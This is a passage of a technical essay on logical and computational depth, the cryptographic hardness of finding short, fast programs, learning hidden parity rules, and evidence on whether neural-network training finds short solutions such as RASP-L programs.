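The result also covers processes without randomness. Coin flips produce a particular program $q$ of $|q|$ bits with probability $2^{-|q|}$. If $q$ always turns $x$ into $y$, then by the inequality $s_2 - s_1$ is at most $|q|$ plus a constant, so a short, fast program can add very little.

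The law allows rapid copying of an object that already exists. One bacterium in a flask of nutrients can become billions within a day, and copying a trained network takes very little time compared with training it. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* describes depth as a lower bound on computing time "in absence of auxiliary information". A finished object to copy from provides all the auxiliary information needed, so the bound does not apply to copying.

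### Computational depth, the speed prior and epiplexity

Logical depth fixes the extra program length and reads off the time. *Computational depth* fixes the time and reads off the extra length. Let $K^t(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps. Then Antunes and colleagues define

$$\text{depth}^t(x) = K^t(x) - K(x)$$

Computational depth measures how many bits longer the shortest description of a string becomes when it must produce the string within a time limit. The string with three programs has a computational depth of 20 bits when the limit is $10^9$ steps and 900 bits when it is 1,000 steps. The two definitions agree, because the logical depth at level $s$ is at most $t$ exactly when the computational depth at time $t$ is less than $s$.

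Computational depth also obeys a slow growth law, but the known proof depends on an unproved assumption. In *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find*, Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues (2006) assume that good pseudorandom generators exist, which stretch a few random bits into many that appear random. They show that, under this assumption, a function computable in polynomial time raises the depth of an $n$-bit string by at most a constant times $\log n$ bits. They add that a fast function could turn a shallow string into one of nearly maximal depth if randomized algorithms could solve every exponential-time problem in polynomial time, which they consider unlikely but cannot exclude. In *Feasible Depth*, Doty and Moser (2007) prove slow growth laws for two other versions of depth, one based on polynomial time and one on machines with finite memory.

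Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* (2002) assigns probabilities to observations on the assumption that long computations are less likely to have produced them. A program of $\ell$ bits that runs for $t$ steps gets a weight of roughly $2^{-\ell}/t$, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit does. In the same example, the 100-bit program that takes $10^{15}$ steps and the 120-bit program that takes $10^9$ have almost equal weight, about $2^{-150}$ each. Levin's $Kt$ balances length against time in the same way.

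*Epiplexity* measures how much structure an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. Finzi and colleagues define it for a random source of data $X$. Among all probability models that run within $T$ steps, take the one that minimizes the length of the model plus the expected length of the data when encoded with its help:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

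The epiplexity is $|P^*|$, the length of the best model. The second term is what remains unpredictable to the observer.

Suppose a pseudorandom generator expands a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The seed and the generator together make a short, fast program for the output, so its complexity is low even with a time limit, and it is also shallow. But an observer who doesn't have the seed can do no better in a reasonable time than treat the bits as coin flips, and a model for coin flips is very short. The epiplexity is therefore close to zero, and nearly all of the million bits count as unpredictable, although hardly any of them are new information by Kolmogorov's measure.

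For real data, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the area between a neural network's loss curve and its final loss. A network that keeps improving for a long time has absorbed more structure, though they caution that this structure may be irrelevant to a particular task. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they prove that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This lower bound grows far more slowly than the epiplexity they observe in natural data. The definition also takes the best model as given and does not count the models that someone had to try and reject before finding it.

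### Why depth is not search cost

Depth, like length, doesn't measure the work of discovering a short program. Let $p$ be the shortest program for some object. If a much shorter program printed $p$, one could run that program and then execute its output, which would produce the object from fewer bits than $p$ has. That is impossible, so $p$ has no description much shorter than itself, and a program that copies out $p$ is close to the shortest that prints it. Copying takes hardly any time, so $p$ is shallow, however long it took to find.

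For example, the five-state champion's 44 bits take a moment to copy, but the program takes 47,176,870 steps to produce its final tape. Despite this long running time, the tape is deep only if no program of similar length can print it much faster.

Depth is more informative about large objects that come from short rules. AlphaZero's weights are an example, because a short recipe can reproduce them by repeating the training. Suppose that a network of this kind has 20 million weights of 16 bits each, or 320 million bits in all, and that its training recipe, including the random seed, takes up 100,000 bits and runs for $10^{21}$ steps. The recipe is then a short but slow description of the weights, and a full list of them is a long but fast one. If no description in between is much better, the weights' logical depth is about $10^{21}$ steps, and their computational depth at a limit of a billion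 steps is nearly 320 million bits.

A genome may be deep in the same way, since evolution took billions of years to produce it from simple beginnings. But it also records many accidents of mutation and survival, which, like coin flips, add length but not depth.

In these cases depth approximates the computing time needed to produce the object once the recipe is known, and excludes the time needed to invent the recipe. The recipe is short, so by the argument above it has little depth. Nobody can prove that the network's weights are deep, because an equally short program might print them sooner. A searcher also doesn't need these exact weights, since a different seed would give a different network that might play just as well.

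### Depth relative to a problem

To bring depth closer to search cost, one has to measure it relative to the problem that the searcher is trying to solve. Given a problem $y$, the depth of a solution $x$ is

$$\text{depth}^t(x|y) = K^t(x|y) - K(x|y)$$

Antunes and colleagues show in *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* that a randomized search can find a solution in time exponential in this depth. Their problems are logical formulas, and a solution assigns true or false to each variable so that the formula is true. The argument works for any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

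Suppose some solution $x$ has a shortest description of $m$ bits given the problem, but its shortest description that works within $t$ steps has $m + d$ bits. Its depth is then $d$. Now consider all the solutions that have a program of at most $m + d$ bits which works within $t$ steps. Anyone who is given the problem can list them, so $x$ can be described by its position on the list. Since $x$ has no description shorter than $m$ bits, the list must contain roughly $2^m$ solutions. There are about $2^{m+d}$ programs of up to that length, so a program chosen at random prints a solution with a probability of about $2^{-d}$. The search therefore takes about

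$$t \cdot 2^{d}$$

steps, apart from polynomial factors.

The length $m$ no longer appears. If the shortest program that prints a solution given the problem has 900 bits, and the shortest that prints it quickly has 920, about a million attempts are enough, because about $2^{900}$ solutions must be as easy to print. Subtracting $K(x|y)$ accounts for the size of the target set, which neither length nor depth does without reference to a problem.

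Antunes and colleagues prove that, if good pseudorandom generators exist, a quick search implies that a shallow solution exists. They also prove that this implication can fail in an unlikely scenario where randomized algorithms are very powerful. For a searcher that uses no randomness, the implication follows from the definition. If the searcher finds a solution $x$ to a problem $y$ in $t$ steps, it is a program that prints $x$ from $y$, so its description must have at least $K^t(x|y)$ bits, which is large if the solution is deep.

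The private key of an encryption system can be shallow by itself but deep relative to the public key. Suppose the private key is 256 random bits, and a fast public procedure turns each private key into a different public key. The private key by itself is shallow because its bits are random. Given the public key, its conditional complexity falls from 256 bits to a constant, because a short program can try every private key until one produces the right public key. But this may take up to $2^{256}$ trials, about $10^{77}$. If there is no shortcut, the shortest fast program for the private key has to contain the key itself, so its depth relative to the public key is about 256 bits.

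| Object | Length | Depth | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | A short loop and the number one million | Shallow | Almost none |
| Five-state Busy Beaver champion | 44 bits | Shallow, since its table is quick to copy | About $8 \times 10^{20}$ steps to run every machine for as long as the champion; far more work to prove that none runs longer |
| Private key of 256 bits | 256 bits alone; a constant given the public key | Shallow alone; about 256 bits given the public key, if there is no shortcut | Up to $2^{256}$ trials without a shortcut |
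| Trained game-playing network | A short recipe, or hundreds of millions of bits of weights | Deep, if no short program prints the weights much faster than training does | One training run for someone with the recipe; otherwise also the work of inventing it |

An algorithm that nobody has found yet is more like the private key than the network. A test that always finishes determines the first program to pass when programs are tried in order, so the shortest description of that program given the test has only constant length, whether the program is easy or nearly impossible to find. Easy and hard algorithms differ in $K^t$, the number of bits a searcher would need, in addition to the test, to produce the algorithm within a reasonable time.

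## Can a program be short and fast and still be infeasible to find?

A short, fast program can be infeasible to find if one-way functions exist. A *one-way function* is fast to compute, but no fast algorithm can work back from its output to an input that produces it, except in a tiny fraction of cases. "Fast" here means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Turning a private key into a public key is an example, provided no fast algorithm can reverse it. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but nearly all of cryptography depends on them.

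### Pseudorandom functions

In 1984 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build short, fast programs that no efficient learner can recover from examples of what they do. They start from a pseudorandom generator $G$ that stretches a random seed of $k$ bits into $2k$ bits. Let $G_0(s)$ be the left half of its output on seed $s$ and $G_1(s)$ the right half. The new function has a secret key $s$ and reads its input one bit at a time, applying $G_0$ for each 0 and $G_1$ for each 1:

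$$F_s(x_1 x_2 \ldots x_n) = G_{x_n}(\cdots G_{x_2}(G_{x_1}(s))\cdots)$$

The key is at the root of a tree that branches at every input bit. With 128-bit keys and inputs, the program consists of the code for $G$ and the key's 128 random bits, and it calls $G$ 128 times per input. The tree has $2^{128}$ leaves, which look like independent coin flips to anyone without the key.

More exactly, let $D$ be any fast algorithm that can ask for the function's value at inputs of its choice and then outputs 0 or 1. If $R$ is a truly random function, then

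$$\left|\Pr[D^{F_s} = 1] - \Pr[D^{R} = 1]\right|$$

shrinks faster than one over any power of $k$. The proof replaces the generator's outputs with real coin flips, one node of the tree at a time. If $D$ asks $q$ questions, it touches at most $q$ nodes on each of the $n$ levels, so at most $nq$ replacements matter. If $D$ could tell the original tree from the fully random one, at least one replacement would have to make a noticeable difference, and $D$ would then be a test that distinguishes the generator's output from coin flips.

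A learner that predicted the function at new inputs better than chance would also be such a test, because a random function's values at old inputs contain no information about its values at new ones. This holds whether the learner's answer is a formula, a neural network or a program much longer than the original.

Engineers use ciphers such as AES, whose code is short and whose key can have as few as 128 bits. Trying every 128-bit key at $10^{18}$ keys a second would take about ten trillion years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling, but the attack does not affect any system in use.

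### Limits on learning simple rules

Rules that seem less contrived than pseudorandom functions can also be hard to learn. In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used cryptography to show this for some very simple kinds of rule, including Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false inputs with AND, OR and NOT.

One of their arguments uses RSA encryption. Anyone can encrypt a number $x$ as $y = x^e \bmod N$, where $e$ and $N$ are public. The owner decrypts it with a secret exponent $d$, because $y^d \bmod N = x$. Suppose a learner is given many encrypted numbers, each labeled with the last bit of the original. An eavesdropper can make these examples without knowing $d$, by choosing numbers and encrypting them. If the learner could predict the last bit of a new number from its encryption noticeably better than chance, the eavesdropper could use the learner to break RSA.

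The rule the learner has to find is short, since $d$ needs no more bits than $N$, which typically has 2,048. To make the rule simple as well, Kearns and Valiant include the values $y, y^2, y^4, y^8, \ldots$ modulo $N$ in each example. The eavesdropper could calculate these anyway, so including them reveals nothing new. Decryption then only requires multiplying together the powers that correspond to the 1s in $d$'s binary form, and a Boolean formula of moderate size can do that.

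### Finding the shortest program that fits

The obstacle in these cases is computation, because a small amount of data would be enough. There are fewer than $2^{1001}$ programs of up to 1,000 bits. A program that is wrong on a tenth of inputs has a chance of $0.9^m$ of fitting $m$ random examples, so with 7,000 examples it is very unlikely that any program this short and this inaccurate fits them all. A learner who found a short program that fits would therefore almost certainly have a good one.

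In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022), Shuichi Hirahara proved that finding the shortest efficient program consistent with given examples is NP-hard. A fast method for finding it would yield fast randomized algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The problem remains hard even if the learner may return a somewhat longer program. Ker-I Ko had asked around 1990 whether the problem was NP-hard and shown that a large family of standard proof techniques could not settle the question.

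*Learning with distributional inverters* (2021) describes a similar problem about circuits. The minimum circuit size problem is to decide, from the complete table of a function's values, whether a circuit of a given size computes the function. Nobody knows yet whether this is NP-hard. Hirahara settled that question for the version where some entries in the table are left blank, which is closer to learning because a learner sees only some of a function's values.

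NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out a method that finds the shortest program for nearly every set of examples that arises in practice.

### Time-bounded complexity and one-way functions

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a result about the average case. Let the time limit for an $n$-bit string be a polynomial $t(n)$ of at least $(1+\varepsilon)n$ steps, for some $\varepsilon > 0$. One-way functions exist if and only if the time-bounded complexity $K^t$ is *mildly hard on average*, which means that for some polynomial $p$, no fast randomized algorithm computes it correctly for more than a fraction

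$$1 - \frac{1}{p(n)}$$

of $n$-bit strings.

One half of the proof constructs a one-way function $f$ from the hardness of $K^t$. The function takes a number $\ell$ and a string of random bits, runs the first $\ell$ bits as a program for $t$ steps, and outputs $\ell$ together with whatever the program printed. Inverting $f$ at $(\ell, x)$ means finding an $\ell$-bit program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps, so anyone who could invert $f$ could compute $K^t(x)$ by trying $\ell = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. An inverter might fail on a few outputs, but one that rarely fails on $f$ must still succeed on most random strings. This is because every $n$-bit string has a program of at most $n + c$ bits, for some constant $c$, so the probability that $f$ outputs a given string paired with its true $K^t$ is at least about $1/(n \cdot 2^c)$ times the probability that coin flips produce that string.

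The other half uses a generator whose outputs have short, fast descriptions. Most random strings don't, so an algorithm that computes $K^t$ could tell the two apart. However, an algorithm that is right on most strings could still be wrong on every output of an ordinary generator, because those outputs are such a small share of all strings. Liu and Pass build a generator whose outputs are spread widely enough to prevent this.

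*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) interprets the theorem to mean that efficient procedures cannot reliably recover a string's description length from the string alone. A rough estimate is easy for most strings, because their shortest program is nearly as long as they are. It is hard to find the exact value for the remaining strings.

One-way functions also make the order of discoveries matter. Without a time limit, describing $x$ and then $y$ given $x$ takes about as many bits as describing $y$ and then $x$ given $y$. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) cites a proof by Longpré and Mocas that this symmetry fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist. For example, a short, fast program can compute a public key from its private key, but not the private key from the public key unless there is a shortcut.

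### A hidden parity rule

Parity shows how much the cost of finding one short program can depend on the searcher. Take inputs of 100 random bits and a hidden set $S$ of 10 positions. The label of an input is 1 if an odd number of those ten bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The number of possible rules is

$$\binom{100}{10} \approx 1.73 \times 10^{13}$$

so about 44 bits are enough to specify one, the same as for a five-state Busy Beaver machine. Any two different rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the wrong candidates. After 64 examples, the chance that any wrong rule still fits is about one in a million.

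Trying every set of ten positions at a billion a second takes up to about five hours. A faster search splits the ten positions into two groups of five, whose parities add up to the label modulo 2. There are only 75,287,520 groups of five. The searcher records each group's parity on the 64 examples as a 64-bit word, then looks for two words whose bitwise sum modulo 2 matches the labels. The whole list fits in about 600 megabytes.

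Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, is faster still. Let $a_i$ be 1 if position $i$ belongs to the hidden set and 0 if it doesn't. Each example, with input bits $x_i$ and label $b$, is then a linear equation:

$$a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2 + \cdots + a_{100} x_{100} = b \pmod 2$$

With three positions instead of 100, the examples 110, 011 and 111 with labels 1, 1 and 0 give

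$$a_1 + a_2 = 1, \qquad a_2 + a_3 = 1, \qquad a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 0$$

Adding the first equation to the third leaves $a_3 = 1$. The second then gives $a_2 = 0$ and the first gives $a_1 = 1$, so the rule is the parity of positions 1 and 3. For 100 positions, about 110 random examples are nearly always enough to determine the rule, and elimination takes roughly $100^3$ (one million) steps. Elimination doesn't use the fact that the set has ten members.

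### Searchers that see only averages

A searcher might be limited to asking for averages over all the examples, such as how often a given rule agrees with the labels. Kearns called these questions *statistical queries*. The true rule agrees 100% of the time and every other rule exactly 50%, even one with nine of the ten positions right, so the searcher can't tell when it is close.

More elaborate questions don't help much. Write $\chi_S(x)$ for the label as $+1$ or $-1$. Any function $g$ with values between $-1$ and $1$ satisfies

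$$\sum_S \left(\mathbb{E}[g(x)\,\chi_S(x)]\right)^2 \le 1$$

where the sum runs over all possible sets. At most $1/\tau^2$ rules can therefore have a correlation with $g$ larger than $\tau$. If the answers are accurate only to within $\tau$, one answer may fit all the other rules equally well, and the question then excludes at most $1/\tau^2$ of them.

Measuring an average to within 0.001 takes about a million examples, and each question then excludes at most a million rules. The searcher may need 17 million questions, each averaged over a million examples, for a total of about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ evaluations, as many as there are candidate rules. Greater precision excludes more rules per question but requires proportionally more examples, so the total stays the same.

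Gradient descent on a full set of examples is a searcher of this kind, because each entry of the gradient is an average. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) cite Kearns's theorem that no such method can learn all parities in polynomial time. They note that Abbe and colleagues extended the result to gradient descent on small batches, with limits on the batch size and the precision of the gradients. Each step on a network with a million weights yields a million answers, so the bound restricts the total computation more than the number of steps.

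Neither blind search nor averaging is hopeless when the description is 44 bits long. With 100 hidden positions out of 1,000, the description grows to about 464 bits and there are $6.4 \times 10^{139}$ candidates, far too many for either method. Elimination, however, needs only about a billion steps, which take roughly a second.

### What noise does

If one label in ten is wrong, each example carries about 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, so identifying a 44-bit rule takes at least 83 examples instead of 44. These errors have little effect on a search method that relies on averages, because the true rule still agrees with 90% of labels and every other rule with 50%.

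Wrong labels do much more harm to elimination, because adding equations also adds up their errors. The sum of 20 equations is correct only 50.6% of the time. One remedy is to pick 100 examples at random, solve them as if all their labels were right, test the resulting rule on other examples, and try again if it fails. The chance that all 100 labels are right is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. At a million steps per attempt, the search still takes less than a minute on average. For 1,000 positions the chance is $0.9^{1000}$, so this remedy needs about $6 \times 10^{45}$ attempts.

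Cryptographers turned this difficulty to use. *Learning with errors*, or LWE, replaces the bits with whole numbers modulo some $q$ and the wrong labels with small random errors. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE*, gives an algorithm for certain combinations of error size and $q$ whose expected time is

$$2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$$

for $n$ unknowns, where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. The improvement over $2^n$ is real but slow to arrive, as $\ln\ln n$ is only about 1.9 for a thousand unknowns and 2.6 for a million.

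### A landscape with no traps

One explanation of why neural networks train so well is that their error has no bad local minima, which are settings of the weights where every small change increases the error even though a better setting exists elsewhere. If gradient descent can always reduce the error further, perhaps it can find any program that the network can express.

Furman and colleagues tested this idea on *tree tensor networks*, which combine their inputs step by step along a tree. Each node's output is linear in each input when the others are held fixed. These networks can express any parity rule, so they can express short, fast targets that gradient descent can't learn in polynomial time. Yet for every target a network can express, any local minimum is global if its weights are as small as possible for the function they compute. From any point that is not a global minimum, some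 path leads to a lower error without ever going up. The proof assumes that the error is averaged over all possible inputs, not a finite sample. They checked the two main theorems by computer.

The obstacle is the flat region around a *saddle point*, where the slope is zero but the error still falls in some direction. For the parity of $n$ inputs, there is a saddle of order at least $n/2$ around a half-learned solution. With 100 inputs, moving a small distance $r$ from it lowers the error by at most roughly a constant times $r^{50}$. A step of 0.1 would lower the error by something like $10^{-50}$, far less than ordinary computer arithmetic can detect next to an error of normal size. The gradient therefore gives almost no indication of which direction lowers the error. Furman and colleagues conjecture that other hard targets cause similar saddles.

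### Hard families and useful algorithms

All of these hard rules come from families chosen for their difficulty. The designer of a pseudorandom function draws its key at random so that it has no pattern, and a nearly correct answer to a parity problem earns no credit. Researchers usually work on problems where they can see partial success, and they can study why a method works as well as what it outputs. The hard rules show that a short program isn't always easy to find, but not that useful algorithms are similarly hard to find.

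These hardness results also can't show that any single program, such as a particular undiscovered learning algorithm, is hard to find. For every program, there is a searcher that prints it first and so finds it immediately. The results therefore apply to a whole family of programs and a searcher that doesn't know which member to look for.

Attacks on ciphers are algorithms, and some have stayed hidden for a long time. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws that "have always existed" in the mathematics of some of the internet's cryptography. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods, so outsiders can't tell how short the attacks are or how much computation it took to find them. The companies say the findings are no immediate threat to the public and don't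 affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

### Which assumptions still stand?

Confidence in a hardness assumption comes mostly from failed attempts to refute it. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that such stress-testing strengthens cryptography. By December 2026, some of the assumptions behind these results had held up much better than others.

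| Assumption | What depends on it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Parity defeats statistical queries | Proved |
| Some NP problems have no fast randomized algorithm | No fast method always finds the shortest program that fits | Open |
| One-way functions exist | Pseudorandom functions; average-case hardness of $K^t$ | Open |
| RSA is secure | The RSA version of Kearns and Valiant's limits | Unproved; a large quantum computer would break it |
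| Unstructured LWE is hard | Encryption based on noisy equations | Standing, with slightly faster attacks in some cases |
| Structured LWE is hard for quantum computers | Long-term scaling of NIST's lattice standards | Refuted for some versions, though not by a practical attack |
| Exponential time hypothesis | Some lower bounds on learning | Refuted |

The structured versions of LWE use equations with a repeating algebraic pattern, which makes keys smaller. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm for some of them that takes about $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that these problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, while generic LWE apparently still does. Although these problems are now easy in the theorists' sense, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates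 that attacking even the smallest standard keys this way would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, which is still out of reach.

Computational Complexity points out that when an assumption is refuted, the results that relied on it lose their proof but may still be true. For instance, *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* appeared in July 2026, three months before the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, but the learning problem it studies may still be hard.

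Assuming that pseudorandom functions exist is safer than assuming that any single encryption system is secure, because any one-way function is enough to build them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), mentions the possibility that we live in "Minicrypt", Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world that has one-way functions but no public-key encryption. In that world RSA would be insecure, so Kearns and Valiant's argument from it would fail, but short, fast functions that nobody can learn would still exist.

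### If P equaled NP

If P, the class of problems that a fast algorithm can solve, were the same as NP, one-way functions could not exist, and we could search efficiently for short, fast programs. It is quick to check whether a program of at most $\ell$ bits reproduces every example in a list within $t$ steps each. If P equaled NP, finding such a program would take time polynomial in $\ell$, $t$ and the number of examples, instead of time that grows like $2^{\ell}$. The same would hold if the program had to be correct on every input of a given size, as long as each answer is quick to check.

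Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) adds that if P = NP, we could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Whether P = NP is still an open question, and Lance Fortnow, who wrote the post, believes that settling it needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

If P equals NP, Levin search already solves these search problems in polynomial time. But its constant factor is exponential in the length of the fast solver, so a proof that P = NP might change nothing in practice.

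Even with a small constant factor, a polynomial-time search can be too slow when each test takes many steps. If testing a learning method means training a network for a week at $10^{18}$ steps a second, one test takes $6 \times 10^{23}$ steps. A search whose running time grew with the square of that number would need about $4 \times 10^{47}$ steps.

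## Does training find the short solution when one exists?

Gradient descent adjusts the numbers in a network, which may run into the millions, using only the error on the training data. It does not measure program length. Yet trained networks often answer correctly on inputs outside that data, which they could not do if they had only memorized their examples. Training must therefore favor rules that are simple in some sense, and experiments have tested whether those rules are the ones with short programs.

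### Random weights mostly encode simple functions

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found a bias towards simplicity in untrained networks. If you choose the weights at random, a short procedure turns them into a function by filling in the network and running it on every input. As with any short sampling procedure, any function that comes up frequently must be simple.

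Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested whether this helps networks to learn. They used functions that take seven bits and return one. Each function is a table of 128 one-bit answers, so there are $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible functions. They drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and estimated the complexity $K$ of each resulting table with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind zip files. The probability of drawing a given function was roughly proportional to $2^{-K}$.

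This preference is just strong enough to offset the larger number of complex functions. There are about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, so if each has a probability of about $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the probability were instead proportional to $2^{-0.9K}$, functions of complexity 120 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20.

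Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions by drawing the weights from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average one, but the complex functions outnumbered them by an even larger factor. They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the 64 training examples, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the other inputs. The networks with the stronger preference made far fewer errors on simple targets, but both kinds did badly on very complex ones. The experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern.

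This is good evidence that networks prefer simple functions when many functions fit the data. It is weaker evidence that training will find a particular short program, because the argument shows only that common functions are simple, and a simple function can still be rare. For example, the parity of a few hidden bits has a short description, but Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the chance of a random network even resembling the right parity falls exponentially with the number of input bits.

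Drawing random weights is also no better than blind search for finding a particular function, because both succeed with probability of about $2^{-K}$, so the rest of the guidance in training has to come from the gradient. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in large models probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds.

### Programs in a transformer's own language

We can learn little about algorithms from a table with 128 entries, because an algorithm should work on inputs of any length. A harder test is to train a network on short inputs and try it on longer ones. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that a transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is likely to pass this test if a short program in a language called RASP-L solves the task.

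RASP-L allows only operations that a transformer's layers can easily perform, such as comparing each item in a sequence with all the earlier ones and averaging the matches. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and it forbids most arithmetic on positions. The conjecture also requires training data varied enough that no shorter program fits it. Zhou and colleagues suggest, as a rough model of training, that a transformer learns the shortest RASP-L program that fits its examples.

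Four of the tasks have short RASP-L programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent item, sorting, and copying a sequence without repeats. Transformers trained on these tasks could also do them on longer inputs than they were trained on. For example, networks trained to count through up to 50 numbers could count through 100 almost perfectly. Addition, parity and copying with repeats have no simple RASP-L program, and networks trained on them did not generalize to longer inputs. On addition and parity, they did no better than chance once the inputs were five or more items longer than in training.

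Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows why the choice of programming language matters. The target rule was "all 20 bits are 1", but the last five bits were 1 in every training example. If networks learned the polynomial of lowest degree that fits, they would ignore those five bits. The transformer checked all twenty. In RASP-L, looking for a zero anywhere in the input takes one line, and leaving out five positions would take more. Zhou and colleagues say that plain multilayer networks don't behave this way. Parity is a one-line program in Python, but only some architectures learn it easily. They note that recurrent networks, which update an internal state one item at a time, tend to extend parity to longer inputs.

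Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, asked how long the training inputs would have to be for an ideal learner. This learner goes through hypotheses from simplest to most complex, keeps the first that fits, and has unlimited computing power. Suppose that a machine with $c$ internal states and no other memory can compute the rule. The learner then needs to see all strings only up to length

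$$2c - 2$$

Parity takes two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", so the seven strings of up to two bits, including the empty string, are enough to identify it. Transformers fail to learn parity from far more data than that, which suggests that their difficulty lies mainly in the search. For some richer classes of rule, such as context-free grammars, Chen and colleagues prove that there is no computable limit on how long the training strings must be.

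Researchers have since moved from RASP-L to C-RASP, a more formal language based on counting. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports on transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for rules that C-RASP can express and fell with length for the others. Proofs support this pattern, but *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) points out that they assume an idealized learner, whose networks settle on a single algorithm as the training inputs get longer. The proofs don't show that gradient descent does the same.

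Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) discuss an apparent counterexample in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*. The task is to decide whether a string contains an even number of *a*'s, and no more than $2k$ of them. C-RASP can express this for any $k$, yet transformers fail to generalize to longer strings even when the limit is only about 50. This may be because the formula is long. It has to list every permitted count (0, 2, 4 and so on), so its length grows in proportion to $k$. A formula for "more than $k$ *a*'s" only has to include the number $k$, which takes about $\log_2 k$ symbols.

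Zetzsche and colleagues prove that the number of examples an ideal learner needs is at most exponential in the length of the formula. This upper limit is polynomial in $k$ for the threshold and possibly exponential in $k$ for parity. Bounded parity may need fewer examples than the limit allows, but the result is consistent with the experiments. In Python, either program would need only about $\log_2 k$ symbols.

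So there is some support for predicting success from program length, if we measure length in a language suited to the architecture. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe and colleagues (2024) doubted even this. They thought a small transformer might well find a short RASP program, but they expected large ones with random starting weights to mix many computations together chaotically. They therefore did not expect a short program to be easy to learn just because it exists.

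### A short solution that training missed

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tried to make training minimize description length directly. Their objective adds the cost of describing the network to the cost of describing the training labels $Y$ with its help, both in bits:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \log_2 p(Y|X)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the weights, and the second is the usual measure of prediction error. The distribution $\beta$ gives a range of values for each weight, so a weight that needn't be precise takes fewer bits. The distribution $\alpha$ describes which values are common in the network. It is a mixture of several bell curves, so a network whose weights repeat a few values takes few bits to describe. Shaw and colleagues prove that for a suitable family of transformers, as the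 networks grow, the lowest possible total is no higher than the total for the best program, up to a constant.

They tested the objective on parity, with 100,000 training strings of 1 to 20 bits and test strings of 21 to 40 bits. They also built a solution by hand using ALTA, a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. The program moves along the string one position per layer and flips a running bit at each 1. The network has 42 layers, enough for the longest test strings.

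| Starting weights | Training objective | Cost of the network | Cost of the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction error only | Not applicable | 25 bits | 56.4% |
| Random | Total description length | 2.8 million bits | 240 bits | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Total description length | 870 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

All three networks got every training example right. Guessing would score about 50% on the longer strings. The network that took 2.8 million bits didn't compress the data, because a plain list of the 100,000 labels takes only 100,000 bits. The hand-built network scored more than 3,000 times better on the quantity that training was supposed to minimize, but the optimizer didn't find that solution. These runs used Adam, a popular form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. Plain stochastic gradient descent did worse,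 scoring 49.6% on the longer strings and fitting even the training labels poorly.

To see what had gone wrong, Shaw and colleagues trained a much smaller network to copy four bits from input to output. A hand-built solution took 99 bits in total, while the best they reached from random weights took 337. In the hand-built network, the weights take only a few values, and $\alpha$ has a narrow peak at each. During training from random weights, the peaks merged into a single broad one, which they call "one potential culprit".

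The merger probably happens because random weights are spread out, so a single broad peak describes them well at first. Moving one weight to a more common value then saves very few bits. The large saving comes only after many weights have gathered at the same few values, so the gradient initially does little to push them there.

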